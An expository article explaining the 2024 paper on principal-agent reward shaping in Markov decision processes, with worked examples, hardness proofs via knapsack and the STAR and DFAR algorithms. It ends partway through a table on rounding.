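# Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in Markov Decision Processes

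## How a principal with a budget can change an agent's policy

A principal-agent problem arises when one party makes the decisions and another has a stake in the results. For instance, an investor who hires a portfolio manager wants high returns, while the manager may care more about avoiding risk or about the fee. Economists have studied such conflicts since the 1970s, and much of their work concerns payments that bring the two sides' interests closer together. *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem when the agent makes a sequence of choices and the principal can promise only a limited sum. She can only add to the rewards the agent already gets, and must decide where to do so. She cannot give orders, remove options or impose fines.

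The paper's motivating example is a navigation app such as Waze. The agent is a driver who wants the fastest route. The principal is the company behind the app, which would also like some drivers to try little-used roads, pass shops that have paid for advertising, and report accidents, something drivers are often reluctant to do. The company can't control what drivers do, but it can offer them points or a coupon.

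### The decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of step-by-step choice, such as choosing roads on a drive across town. It has five parts, written $(S, A, P, R, H)$. The states $S$ are the situations the driver can be in, such as the junctions of the road network. The actions $A$ are the roads out of each junction. The transition function $P(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, since a road may be clear or blocked. The reward $R(s,a)$ is the number the driver immediately receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps before the drive ends. Every drive begins in the same state, $s_0$.

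A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Its value is the total reward that it brings on average:

$$V(\pi,R)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}R(s_i,\pi(s_i))\Big].$$

$V_s(\pi,R)$ is the same quantity for a drive that starts from state $s$. The Q function is more local. It gives the worth of taking one particular action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a,R)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V_{s'}(\pi,R).$$

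Suppose a side street gives a driver an immediate reward of 0.1, then leads to a clear road worth 0.7 with probability 0.8 or a blocked one worth 0.2 with probability 0.2. Its Q value is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.7. If the main road has a Q value of 0.75, the driver stays on it, but a coupon worth 0.05 for taking the side street makes the two equal.

### The game and Problem P1

The principal and the agent share one MDP but have separate reward functions, $R^P$ and $R^A$, with values between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair. The principal moves first by announcing a bonus function $R^B$, which adds a non-negative reward to each state-action pair. The bonuses can't sum to more than her budget $B$. The agent then picks the policy that maximises its own reward plus the bonuses, and the principal receives the $R^P$ rewards that this policy generates. This is a Stackelberg game, in which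 a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds.

The model assumes that the principal knows the agent's rewards and that the agent plans perfectly and trusts the promise. The agent's response is then predictable, so the game comes down to one optimisation problem for the principal, which Ben-Porat and colleagues label P1:

$$\max_{R^B}\;V(\pi,R^P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}R^B(s,a)\le B,\quad R^B(s,a)\ge 0,\quad \pi\in\mathcal{A}(R^A+R^B).$$

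Here $\mathcal{A}(R)$ is the set of policies with the highest value under reward $R$, so the last condition requires $\pi$ to be a best response to the bonuses.

The principal's objective does not include the cost of the bonuses, so she gains nothing by leaving part of her budget unspent.

The budget also caps the bonuses promised, which can differ a good deal from the bonuses paid. Suppose the driver meets rain or dry weather with equal probability, and the company promises a coupon worth 0.3 in each case, at two different states. Each drive pays out only 0.3, but the full 0.6 counts toward the budget in P1. Conversely, if a driver passes the same junction three times in one drive and takes the same road each time, the bonus there is paid three times but counted once in P1. Ben-Porat and colleagues say their methods also work when the cap applies to the bonuses the agent actually receives.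 However, the appendix they cite for this covers a different variation, in which a unit of bonus costs the principal more at some state-action pairs than at others, as when an employee needs more persuading to take on a hard project than a routine one.

### Six roads and a small budget

The following example has the same structure as the first example in the 2024 paper, but its numbers are new and stay within the limit of 1 on each reward. Transitions are deterministic, and the drive takes two steps.

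| Step | Agent's reward | Principal's reward |
|---|---|---|
| s0 → s1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| s0 → s2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| s1 → s3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| s1 → s4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| s2 → s4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| s2 → s5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Since nothing is left to chance, a policy amounts to a path, and there are four.

| Path | Agent's total | Principal's total | Agent's loss against the best path |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 → s1 → s4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
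| s0 → s1 → s3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| s0 → s2 → s4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| s0 → s2 → s5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With no bonus, the agent's default policy is to go through s1 to s4, which gives the principal 0.2. A budget below 0.2 changes nothing. With a budget of 0.2, she can put all of it on the step from s1 to s3, which raises the agent's total for that path to 0.9 and her own total to 0.6. She could instead use the same budget to induce the path through s2 to s4, but that would give her only 0.5. Increasing the budget further doesn't help her until it reaches 0.4, when she can induce the path to s5 and get 1.0, the most she can get in this MDP.

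A budget of 0.4 works only if the principal puts it on the right steps. Let $x$ be the bonus on the step from s0 to s2, and $y$ the bonus on the step from s2 to s5. The path to s5 must at least match the default, so $0.5+x+y\ge 0.9$. It must also at least match the path through s2 to s4, so $0.5+x+y\ge 0.7+x$. The conditions reduce to $x+y\ge 0.4$ and $y\ge 0.2$. A bonus of 0.2 on each step satisfies both, and so does 0.4 on the last step alone.

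Putting all 0.4 on the first step fails because an early bonus adds the same amount to every continuation, including those the principal does not want. The agent collects the bonus for entering s2 and then goes to s4, for a total of 1.1, compared with 0.9 for going on to s5. The principal spends her entire budget and gets 0.5, less than she could have had by spending half of it.

The agent's Q function gives one good way to place the bonuses. At s0, the default action has a Q value of 0.9 and the turn to s2 has 0.7. At s2, the two actions have Q values of 0.4 and 0.2. The gap is 0.2 in both states, so adding a bonus of 0.2 to the lower-valued action in each state gives the even split.

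### Which policies a budget can buy

Ben-Porat and colleagues call a policy *B-implementable* if some bonus function with a total of at most $B$ makes it optimal for the agent. The path to s5 is 0.4-implementable but not 0.3-implementable. A *minimal implementation* of a policy is a bonus function that makes the policy optimal with the lowest total promised bonus. One always exists because the bonus functions that fit the budget and make the policy optimal form a closed set, so one of them attains the lowest total. A policy can have more than one minimal implementation, as the two working ways of placing 0.4 on the path to s5 show.

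One can solve P1 directly by working out the lowest total for every policy, discarding those whose total exceeds $B$, and keeping the remaining policy that the principal likes best. This takes a minute with four paths, but twenty states with two actions each give more than a million policies, and every further state doubles that number. A translation from the knapsack problem shows that P1 is NP-hard (at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast exact method), so a cleverer search does not remove the difficulty in general.

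### Ties and jumps

At a budget of exactly 0.4, the agent is indifferent between s5 and its default. In P1, the agent breaks such ties in the principal's favour. Ben-Porat and colleagues concede that this assumption loses some generality, and it matters because the principal's utility jumps at these points. In their example, the agent chooses once between going right, which gives it 1 and the principal 0, and going left, which gives it 0 and the principal 1. If the principal offers a bonus of 1 for going left, the agent goes left and she gets 1, but if she offers 0.999, it goes right and she gets nothing.

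In the six-road example, if the principal promises 0.399 on the last step to s5, the agent stays on its default path and she gets 0.2, when she could have had 0.6 by promising 0.2 elsewhere. A principal who slightly underestimates what the agent gives up can therefore lose the whole benefit of her bonus.

The jumps also make P1 harder to solve computationally. P1 is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimisation (the agent's) sits inside another (the principal's). Common methods for such problems improve a solution through small adjustments, but here a small adjustment usually has no effect and occasionally causes a large change.

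In an MDP without cycles, the principal can remove the ties with very little money. She adds a tiny bonus to each action of the policy she wants, doubling it with each step back from the end. In the example, she could start from 0.2 on each step and add 0.001 to the last step and 0.002 to the first. The path to s5 is then worth 0.903 to the agent, the detour to s4 is worth 0.902, and the default is still worth 0.9. Because of the doubling, an agent that leaves the intended policy at any step loses more than it could recover by collecting all the later bonuses. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the total addition can be as small as the principal likes, but it can't be zero. If she has exactly 0.4 and the agent breaks ties against her, she has to settle for s3 and 0.6.

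### Where the problem came from

"Reward shaping" had an established meaning long before 2024, and it is close to the opposite of this one. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trial and error, and designers often add rewards as hints to speed the learning up. The danger is that the hints change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer attaches a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each state, and adds to each move from $s$ to $s'$ the reward

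$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the learner discounts the future. Shaping of this form leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and no other form guarantees as much for every MDP. Brown University (2024) gives the intuition in lecture slides for the case without discounting: the extra rewards around any loop have to sum to zero, or the learner could profit by going in circles.

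Suppose that s2 in the example has a potential of 0.4 and every other state has a potential of zero. Entering s2 then adds 0.4 to the agent's reward, and leaving it subtracts 0.4. All four paths keep their old totals, so the agent keeps its default policy. This construction does not help the principal, who wants to change that policy. She also could not subtract the 0.4, because her bonuses cannot be negative.

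The idea of steering by promises alone comes from game theory. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2003), in *K-Implementation*, studied an interested party who cannot change the rules of a one-shot game but can reliably promise payments for particular outcomes. In their example, two players each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A player alone on the fast one gets 6 and a player alone on the slow one gets 4, but if they share a provider, each gets 3 on the fast one or 2 on the slow one. The interested party promises to pay player 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and player 2 10 if both choose the slow one. Player 1 now does best with the fast provider whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does best with the slow one whatever player 1 does. They therefore choose different providers, and the interested party pays nothing because both promises apply only when the players choose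 the same one.

Monderer and Tennenholtz measure cost by what the party must pay, which here is zero. Under a cap on promises like the one in P1, the cost would be 20. The method depends on having two players, because each promise covers a situation that the other player's choice then prevents. It does not work with a single agent and deterministic transitions, because a promise on a path that the principal does not want only makes that path more attractive. The approach is still used in settings with several parties. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) applies it to transport operators, with transfers that make the target choice best for each operator regardless of what the other does.

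Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, extended the question to MDPs. Their running example is a child who prefers to stop at the park on the walk home from school, and whose parents can offer limited treats. Their budget condition differs from the one in P1. It is $V(\pi,\Delta)\le D_{\max}$, where $\Delta$ is the bonus function, $\pi$ is the policy it induces, and $V$ now discounts later rewards. This caps the expected discounted payment under the policy the agent actually follows. Ignoring discounting, the two weather coupons would use 0.3 of this budget, against 0.6 of the budget in P1. A bonus in an unlikely state therefore uses little of Zhang and Parkes's budget but counts in full in P1, so the two models can favour different policies for the same nominal budget.

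They proved that their version is also NP-hard, and that it stays NP-hard if the principal subtracts the bonuses from her own utility. To solve instances, they wrote a mixed integer program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each of these variables records whether the agent takes a given action in a given state. Other constraints force each recorded action to be better for the agent than every alternative by a small margin, which avoids ties. On a 2008 desktop computer, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took four to seven minutes, and the growth looked exponential.

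The task becomes much easier when the principal already knows which policy she wants. Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning*, gave a linear program for that case, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even at large sizes. A workshop paper, *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* by Zhang and Parkes (2008), writes such a program out. It minimises the expected payment under the target policy $\pi_T$, subject to the spending cap, non-negative bonuses, and the condition

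$$(P_{\pi_T}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi_T})^{-1}(R+\Delta)\ \ge\ \varepsilon$$

for every action $a$ other than the target's. The inverse matrix converts rewards into long-run values. The first bracket compares where the target action leads with where the alternative leads, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin against ties. Once $\pi_T$ is settled, everything in the condition is linear in the bonuses, just as $x+y\ge 0.4$ and $y\ge 0.2$ were for the path to s5. Pricing one policy is easy, then, and the hardness of P1 lies in choosing among policies. None of this earlier work offered a fast method for that choice with a proven limit on its error.

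## Decision trees with chance: hardness and the STAR algorithm

Ben-Porat and colleagues found such a method for two classes of MDP. One is the *stochastic tree*, in which every state except the first has exactly one parent, but an action may lead by chance to any of several children. A supply chain can have this shape. A firm chooses a source of raw materials, what arrives depends on chance, and the firm then chooses how to manufacture with it.

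Without chance, P1 would be easy on a tree. Each policy would lead to a single leaf (a state where the process ends), and a tree has fewer leaves than states, so the principal could work out the price of each leaf and choose the best one she can afford. When transitions are random, one policy can end at many leaves, and she has to decide which parts of the tree to spend her budget on.

### The knapsack reduction

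In the knapsack problem, there are $n$ items and a bag with capacity $C$. Item $i$ has weight $c_i$ and value $v_i$, and the aim is to find the most valuable set of items whose total weight is at most $C$. The problem is one of Karp's 21 NP-complete problems, a classic list of hard problems (Chen, Lian and colleagues, 2025, *Weakly Approximating Knapsack in Subquadratic Time*).

Ben-Porat and colleagues turn any knapsack problem into a small tree. The first transition leads to one of $n$ states, each with probability $1/n$. In state $i$, the default action gives the agent $c_i$ and the principal nothing, while the other action gives the agent nothing and the principal $v_i$. The budget $B$ equals the capacity $C$. (The original construction uses agent rewards of 0 and $-c_i$, which differ by the same amount, but this version keeps all rewards between 0 and 1 once the weights and values are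 scaled down.)

The agent switches in state $i$ exactly when the bonus on the second action is at least $c_i$, so the principal's utility is

$$V(\pi,R^P)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,:\,R^B_i\ge c_i}v_i,$$

where $R^B_i$ is the bonus for switching in state $i$. Any set of items that fits in the bag gives her an affordable set of bonuses: she promises $c_i$ for each item in the set. Conversely, any bonus function within her budget gives a set of items that fits in the bag, namely those for which the bonus is at least $c_i$. The best knapsack has value $v^*$ exactly when the best bonus function is worth $v^*/n$ to her. A fast exact method for P1 would therefore solve every knapsack problem, which makes P1 NP-hard even on trees this shallow.

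Here is an example with three states.

| State | Agent's loss from switching | Principal's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose the budget is 0.7. State 1 offers the largest gain, but buying it leaves only 0.2, which is not enough for either of the others, so the principal gets 0.9/3 = 0.3. States 2 and 3 together cost exactly 0.7 and give her 1.3/3, or about 0.433, which is the most she can get with this budget.

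Simple rules don't reliably find the best set. Choosing the state with the largest gain first fails in this example. Choosing by gain per unit of budget works, because it starts with state 3 and leaves enough budget for state 2. With a budget of 0.5, however, this rule leads to choosing state 3 and leaving 0.2 unused, when state 1 alone would have been better.

### The same promises under other caps

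The principal can't pay for all three states because the promises add up to 1.2, which is over the cap of 0.7. But only one of the three states occurs in any run, so the agent collects 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3, an average of 0.4. If the cap applied to the expected payment, as in Zhang and Parkes's model, she could afford all three and get 2.2/3, or about 0.733.

The problem can still be hard under that cap. If the principal could spend only 0.7/3 in expectation, she would face the original choice again, with every weight and the capacity divided by three. Zhang and Parkes proved hardness for their model with a different construction, in which the agent reaches the items one after another and takes or leaves each. The agent collects every bonus promised for the items it takes, so total promises and total payments are equal once the rewards are adjusted for discounting.

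*Sequential Contract Design for Budgeted Crowdsourcing* (Feldman, Gkatzelis and colleagues, 2026) uses a third kind of cap, which requires total payments to stay within the budget whatever happens. The three promises would also satisfy this cap, because the most the agent can collect in one run is 0.5. In the paper's model, a principal hires several workers whose effort she can't see, and pays them according to the quality of their results. If she could see effort, she would pay each chosen worker's cost, and the problem would again be a knapsack problem. Since she can't, she has to reserve money for bonuses she may never pay. But she approaches the workers one at a time, so any money one worker fails to earn is available for the next. In P1 the principal makes all her promises at the start, so she can't reuse money like this.

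### The price of changing one action

In the three-state example, the price of a switch is simply the reward that the agent gives up on the spot. In a deeper tree, the action also affects what happens later, and the Q function takes account of this. Let $\pi^A$ be the agent's default policy, and suppose that the principal wants action $a'$ in state $s$ but no other change. Write $Q_s(a)$ for the agent's Q value of action $a$ in state $s$ under the default policy, without bonuses. As in the six-road example, she has to promise the gap between the two actions:

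$$R^B(s,a')=Q_s(\pi^A(s))-Q_s(a').$$

If she also wants changes further down the tree, this price might seem to depend on them. Bonuses below $s$ could make $a'$ more attractive, and an algorithm would then have to recalculate the price at $s$ for every possible pattern of bonuses below it. Ben-Porat and colleagues avoid this with what they call Observation 1. If $R^B$ is a minimal (cheapest) implementation of $\pi$, then for every state $s$

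$$V_s(\pi^A,R^A)=V_s(\pi,R^A+R^B).$$

In other words, the agent is exactly as well off as it would have been with no principal at all.

The proof is by induction from the leaves, where the agent has nothing left to earn and both sides are zero. Suppose the equation holds at every child of $s$. Then the bonuses below $s$ leave the value of each child unchanged, so $a'$ is still worth its old Q value to the agent. The bonus at $s$ exactly covers the difference between this value and that of the default action, so the equation also holds at $s$.

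Adding a choice at the top of the three-state example illustrates this. The agent can either leave, which gives it 0.6 and the principal nothing, or enter the lottery over the three states. Without a payment, the lottery is worth (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3)/3 = 0.4 to the agent, so it leaves. A promised payment of 0.2 for entering makes it indifferent.

Suppose the principal also promises 0.5 for switching in state 1. The agent gives up 0.5 there and receives 0.5 in return, so the lottery is still worth 0.4 and entry still costs 0.2. This holds whichever states she buys. With a total budget of 0.7, she has 0.5 left after paying for entry. She can no longer afford states 2 and 3 together, and her best purchase is state 1 alone, which gives her 0.3.

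The principal could try to attract the agent into the lottery by promising more than necessary in the states below. But the agent reaches each of those states only a third of the time, so she would have to promise an extra 0.6 in total to raise the value of the lottery by 0.2. In a tree, a promise lower down never raises the value of an earlier choice by more than the same promise made at that choice, and it usually raises it by less.

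The exception is a transition that is certain, where the two placements cost the same. This is why the path to s5 in the six-road example has more than one minimal implementation. (The six roads become a tree if s4, which has two parents, is split into two end states.) If the principal puts all 0.4 on the last step, s2 is worth 0.6 to the agent instead of the default 0.4, so the equation fails at s2. Observation 1 therefore doesn't hold for every minimal implementation, but it does hold for the one that pays at each state where behaviour changes, which is the only kind the algorithm needs.

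### How STAR works

Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm, STAR (Stochastic Trees principal-Agent Reward shaping), uses dynamic programming. It solves small parts of the problem once, stores the answers and builds the larger solution from them.

STAR first divides the budget into steps of size $\varepsilon$, giving the grid $0,\varepsilon,2\varepsilon,\dots,B$. It then works through the tree from the leaves to the root. At each state $s$, it calculates the price $r(a)$ of every action from the formula above; the default action is free. For each amount $b$ on the grid, it computes how much the principal could get from the subtree rooted at $s$ if she had $b$ to spend there.

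It answers in two stages. The first assumes that the agent takes action $a$ and divides $b$ among the subtrees of the children $s_1,\dots,s_k$ in the best possible way:

$$U_a(s,b)=R^P(s,a)+\max_{b_1+\dots+b_k=b}\;\sum_{i=1}^{k}P(s,a,s_i)\,U(s_i,b_i).$$

With two children, STAR tries every split on the grid. With more, it adds one child at a time, finding the best split between the new child and all the earlier ones together. The second stage pays for the action itself:

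$$U(s,b)=\max_{a\,:\,\lceil r(a)\rceil\le b}\;U_a\big(s,\,b-\lceil r(a)\rceil\big),$$

where $\lceil r(a)\rceil$ is the price rounded up to the grid.

In the example, a grid with steps of 0.1 needs no rounding. State 1 is worth 0.9 to the principal if she has at least 0.5 to spend there, and nothing otherwise. State 2 is worth 0.7 if she has at least 0.4, and state 3 is worth 0.6 if she has at least 0.3. Combining the three gives the following table.

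| Budget for the three states | Best purchase | Principal's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | Nothing | 0 |
| 0.3 | State 3 | 0.200 |
| 0.4 | State 2 | 0.233 |
| 0.5 or 0.6 | State 1 | 0.300 |
| 0.7 | States 2 and 3 | 0.433 |

At the root, STAR compares leaving, which is free and gives the principal nothing, with entering, which costs 0.2. With a total budget of 0.7, she has 0.5 left for the lottery, so entering gives her 0.3.

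Finally, STAR goes back down the tree to recover the bonuses. It assigns a bonus of 0.2 for entering and passes the remaining 0.5 to the three states. The best split gives all of it to state 1, as a bonus for switching. These bonuses are the exact amounts, and STAR uses the rounded amounts only to track the budget.

The paper is inconsistent about the direction of rounding. In the prose, STAR charges the next grid amount above the price, and the proof of its guarantee also rounds up. The pseudocode, however, appears to subtract the largest grid amount that does not exceed the price. An implementation of STAR should round up, because rounding down undercounts the prices and the final promises could then exceed the budget.

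### What the guarantee allows

Rounding up wastes at most $\varepsilon$ at each state, or $\varepsilon|S|$ in total, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Ben-Porat and colleagues compensate by giving STAR a larger budget. Their Theorem 4 concerns a tree in which each state has at most $k$ children and the principal's best possible utility with budget $B$ is $V^P_\star$. If STAR runs with a budget of $B+\varepsilon|S|$, its bonuses give her at least $V^P_\star$, and the running time is $O(|A||S|k(B/\varepsilon)^3)$. Setting $\varepsilon=B\alpha/|S|$ turns the enlarged budget into $B(1+\alpha)$ and the running time into

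$$O\big(|A||S|k(|S|/\alpha)^3\big).$$

For a tree with 100 states and $\alpha=0.1$, a principal with a budget of 0.7 must be ready to promise up to 0.77. The grid has about 1,000 steps, so the cubed term is a billion. With two actions and two children per state, the whole expression comes to 4 × 10¹¹ operations, or about seven minutes at a billion operations a second, ignoring the constant hidden by the O notation. The agent makes a choice in roughly 50 of the states, so there are about 10¹⁵ policies. Checking them all at the same speed would take 13 days. Doubling the number of states multiplies STAR's time by 16 and squares the number of policies.

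The cube of $|S|/\alpha$ can also be reduced to a square. It comes from solving the division among children separately for every amount $b$, but the table for the largest amount already contains the answers for all the smaller ones. Reusing that table cuts the example to 4 × 10⁸ operations, which take less than a second.

Theorem 4 compares STAR's result with the optimum for a smaller budget than the one STAR may use. In the lottery without the entry choice, the optimum for a budget of 0.7 is 0.433. With a budget of 0.8, STAR buys states 1 and 3 and gets 0.5, which beats the benchmark, but a principal with a firm limit of 0.7 can't make those promises.

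She can instead run STAR with her true budget. Rounding up ensures that it never overspends, but it may miss the best policy. With steps of 0.2, the prices of the three states become 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the highest grid amount within her budget is 0.6. STAR then buys state 1 and gets 0.3, which is 31% less than the optimum. A finer grid fixes this example, but not every case. If the best set of changes costs exactly $B$ and one of the prices falls between two grid amounts, rounding up pushes the set's cost over the budget, however small the steps are. The proof then guarantees only the optimum for a budget of $B-\varepsilon|S|$, which can be much lower than the optimum for $B$ because the principal's utility jumps.

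Ben-Porat and colleagues call STAR a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS). For the knapsack problem, Chen and colleagues use that term for methods that stay within the capacity and reach at least $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the best value, in time polynomial in the number of items and $1/\varepsilon$. They treat reaching the full best value with the capacity multiplied by $1+\varepsilon$ as a separate goal, and STAR's guarantee is of this second kind. The two goals are equally hard in the plain knapsack problem because weight and value play symmetric roles. The same idea suggests a version of STAR that puts the grid on the principal's utility and records the smallest budget needed for each level, but Ben-Porat and colleagues do not develop one.

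"Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in Markov Decision Processes" does show that the budget need not grow if the agent will give up a small total $\delta$ of its own utility when this benefits the principal. STAR can then round the promises down in steps of $\delta/|S|$, and the agent absorbs the shortfall. The principal gets at least as much as she could have got with the same budget from a strictly selfish agent.

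### Unlimited budgets and unequal costs

With no cap, the principal can work out the policy that is best for her, $\pi^P$, and promise the agent the difference in Q values wherever that policy departs from the agent's default. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this is the cheapest way to induce $\pi^P$, so she can calculate the promises with a formula instead of searching for them. In the example with the entry choice, she promises 0.2 for entering and 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in the three states. These promises total 1.4, and she gets 0.733.

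STAR extends to unequal bonus costs by charging $C(r(a),s,a)$ instead of $r(a)$, where $C(r,s,a)$ is the cost of promising $r$ for action $a$ in state $s$. For example, if promises in state 3 of the lottery cost double, that state's price rises from 0.3 to 0.6. States 2 and 3 together then cost 1.0, which exceeds the budget of 0.7, so the best purchase is state 1.

This extension can also cap expected payments, which may be why Ben-Porat and colleagues cite it for that purpose. If only one action leads to each state, the principal can set the cost of a promise to its size times the probability of reaching that state along its only route. In the lottery, each promise then costs a third of its size, and the three together cost 0.4.

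Ben-Porat and colleagues state that the proof of Theorem 4 carries over unchanged to unequal costs. This isn't true for every cost function, because the cheapest place for a bonus may no longer be the state where behaviour changes. Suppose each unit promised for entering the lottery costs 4, while promises elsewhere still cost 1. Paying for entry at the root then costs 0.8. The principal could instead promise 0.2 for the default action in each of the three states, for a total cost of 0.6. This raises the value of the lottery from 0.4 to 0.6, which makes the agent willing to enter. The modified STAR cannot find this option because it always places the bonus at the state where behaviour changes.

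## Deterministic processes: hardness, the DFAR algorithm and its simulation

STAR needs every state to have a single parent, but road networks rarely have this structure because different routes often meet at the same junction. Ben-Porat and colleagues point out that STAR would then assign a shared junction several budgets, one for each road into it. Suppose a driver is equally likely to end up on either of two side streets, and both lead to a junction w, where changing the driver's action costs 0.4. STAR divides the budget between the two streets, so it treats w as two separate states. With a budget of 0.4, it might place the bonus at w only if the driver arrives by the first street. Since a single bonus at w applies on both routes, 0.4 is enough to change the action on both, but STAR counts the bonus twice and overestimates the cost as 0.8.

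The second class of problems that Ben-Porat and colleagues solve is *deterministic decision processes* (DDPs), in which each action leads to one certain next state and routes can merge. The six-road example is a DDP in which the routes through s1 and s2 can meet at s4.

### What a path costs

In a DDP without cycles, a simple test shows which policies the principal can afford. Ben-Porat and colleagues call it Observation 2. She can induce a policy $\pi$ exactly when following it costs the agent at most $B$ of its own reward:

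$$V(\pi^A,R^A)-V(\pi,R^A)\ \le\ B,$$

where $\pi^A$ is the agent's default policy.

One direction follows from the agent's choice. If a bonus function $R^B$ within the budget makes $\pi$ optimal, then the bonuses that the agent collects under $\pi$ must at least make up for the reward it gives up:

$$V(\pi^A,R^A)-V(\pi,R^A)\ \le\ V(\pi,R^B).$$

The agent visits each state at most once, so it can't collect more than the total promised. The right-hand side is therefore at most $B$, as the test requires.

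For the other direction, let the policy follow the path $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_H$ with actions $a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}$, and let $V_{s}$ be the agent's default value from state $s$. The principal promises the usual gap in Q values at each step:

$$r_i=V_{s_i}-R^A(s_i,a_i)-V_{s_{i+1}}.$$

These promises make the agent indifferent between the path and its default at every state. When they are added up, each value $V_{s_i}$ after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and $V_{s_H}$ is zero because nothing follows the last state. What remains is

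$$\sum_{i=0}^{H-1} r_i=V(\pi^A,R^A)-V(\pi,R^A).$$

The promises sum to the agent's loss, so they fit the budget whenever that loss is at most $B$. On the path to s5, for instance, the two promises of 0.2 sum to the loss of 0.4.

This equality can fail when transitions are random. In the lottery over three states, the promises total 1.2, but the agent loses only 0.4 on average by switching everywhere, because it reaches just one of the states. With a budget of 0.7, the policy passes the test even though the principal can't afford the promises.

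### Why choosing a path is still hard

Computing the budget needed for one path is easy, but merging routes can create a huge number of paths. Suppose an agent meets the three knapsack items one after another. At each item it can take one of two roads, which join again before the next item. One road rewards only the agent, by the item's weight, and the other rewards only the principal, by the item's value. A budget of 0.7 is again enough for items 2 and 3, but the principal now gets the full 1.3 because the agent reaches every item. With 20 items, such a network has 61 states and more than a million paths.

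To prove that P1 is NP-hard on DDPs, Ben-Porat and colleagues start from the weight-constrained shortest path problem. Each edge $e$ of a graph has a cost $c_e$ and a weight $w_e$, and the task is to find the cheapest path whose total weight is at most $W$. A traveller who wants the cheapest route that takes no more than five hours faces this problem, with hours as the weights. The translation turns each edge into an action with rewards

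$$R^P=-c_e,\qquad R^A=-w_e.$$

The principal now wants the cheapest path, and the agent's default is the lightest one. If the lightest path weighs $W_{\min}$, the budget is $B=W-W_{\min}$. By Observation 2, the principal can induce exactly those paths that weigh at most $W_{\min}+B=W$. Her best affordable path is therefore the solution to the original problem, and a fast exact method for P1 on DDPs would solve every problem of this kind. (The rewards here are negative. When all paths have the same number of edges, scaling the rewards and adding a constant to each brings them between 0 and 1 without changing which path is best.)

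An NP-hard problem can still have a fast method that comes very close to the optimum. Bismuth and Segal-Halevi (2026), in *An Approximation Notion between P and FPTAS*, define a class of problems that lies between those with a fast exact method and those with an FPTAS. They show that the class includes an NP-hard family of weight-constrained shortest path problems.

### DFAR on the six roads

DFAR (Deterministic Finite horizon principal-Agent Reward shaping) starts from the end states and works backwards. At each state, it lists the pairs of total rewards that the agent and the principal could get from that state onward. It deletes every pair that another pair matches or beats for both. The remaining pairs form the *Pareto frontier*.

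| State | Pairs found (agent, principal) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| s3, s4, s5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| s1 | (0.2, 0.5), (0.4, 0.1) | Both |
| s2 | (0.4, 0.1), (0.2, 0.6) | Both |
| s0 | (0.7, 0.6), (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.5), (0.5, 1.0) | All except (0.7, 0.5) |

Each pair at s0 is the sum of the first step's rewards and a pair at the next state. The step to s1 has rewards (0.5, 0.1) and produces the first two pairs, while the step to s2 has rewards (0.3, 0.4) and produces the other two. DFAR drops (0.7, 0.5), the path through s2 to s4, because (0.7, 0.6) gives the agent the same total reward and the principal more.

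Deleting the worse of two pairs early is safe because any earlier step adds the same rewards to both and so preserves their order. By Observation 2, the better pair also costs the principal no more to induce.

DFAR uses the budget only at this stage. The agent's default total is 0.9. With $B=0.2$, the agent's own reward must be at least $0.9-0.2=0.7$, which leaves (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.6). DFAR chooses the second, then traces the path back and places a bonus of 0.2 on the step from s1 to s3. With $B=0.4$, the minimum falls to 0.5, so all three pairs qualify. DFAR chooses (0.5, 1.0) and places a bonus of 0.2 on each step to s5. Since the frontier at s0 does not depend on $B$, one run gives the answer for every budget.

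### Guarantees and rounding

If all rewards are multiples of $\varepsilon$, the agent's total over $H$ steps can take at most $H/\varepsilon+1$ values. The frontier holds at most one pair for each value, so it stays small however many paths there are. Theorem 5 of Ben-Porat and colleagues states that, for such rewards and a DDP without cycles, DFAR finds the exact optimum in time

$$O\Big(\frac{|S||A|H}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{|A|H}{\varepsilon}\Big).$$

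As written, the theorem guarantees this utility for every policy that is optimal for the agent under the bonuses. But the guarantee holds only with the tie-breaking assumption from P1, because the bonuses leave the agent indifferent between the chosen path and its default.

DFAR first rounds other rewards to multiples of $\varepsilon$. By Corollary 1, a principal who runs it with a budget of $B+H\varepsilon$ gets a utility of at least $V^P_\star-H\varepsilon$, where $V^P_\star$ is her best possible utility with budget $B$.

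This corollary has a gap if DFAR rounds rewards down and calculates its promises from the rounded rewards. An example is a single choice among three actions, with $B=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Action | Agent's reward | Rounded | Principal's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
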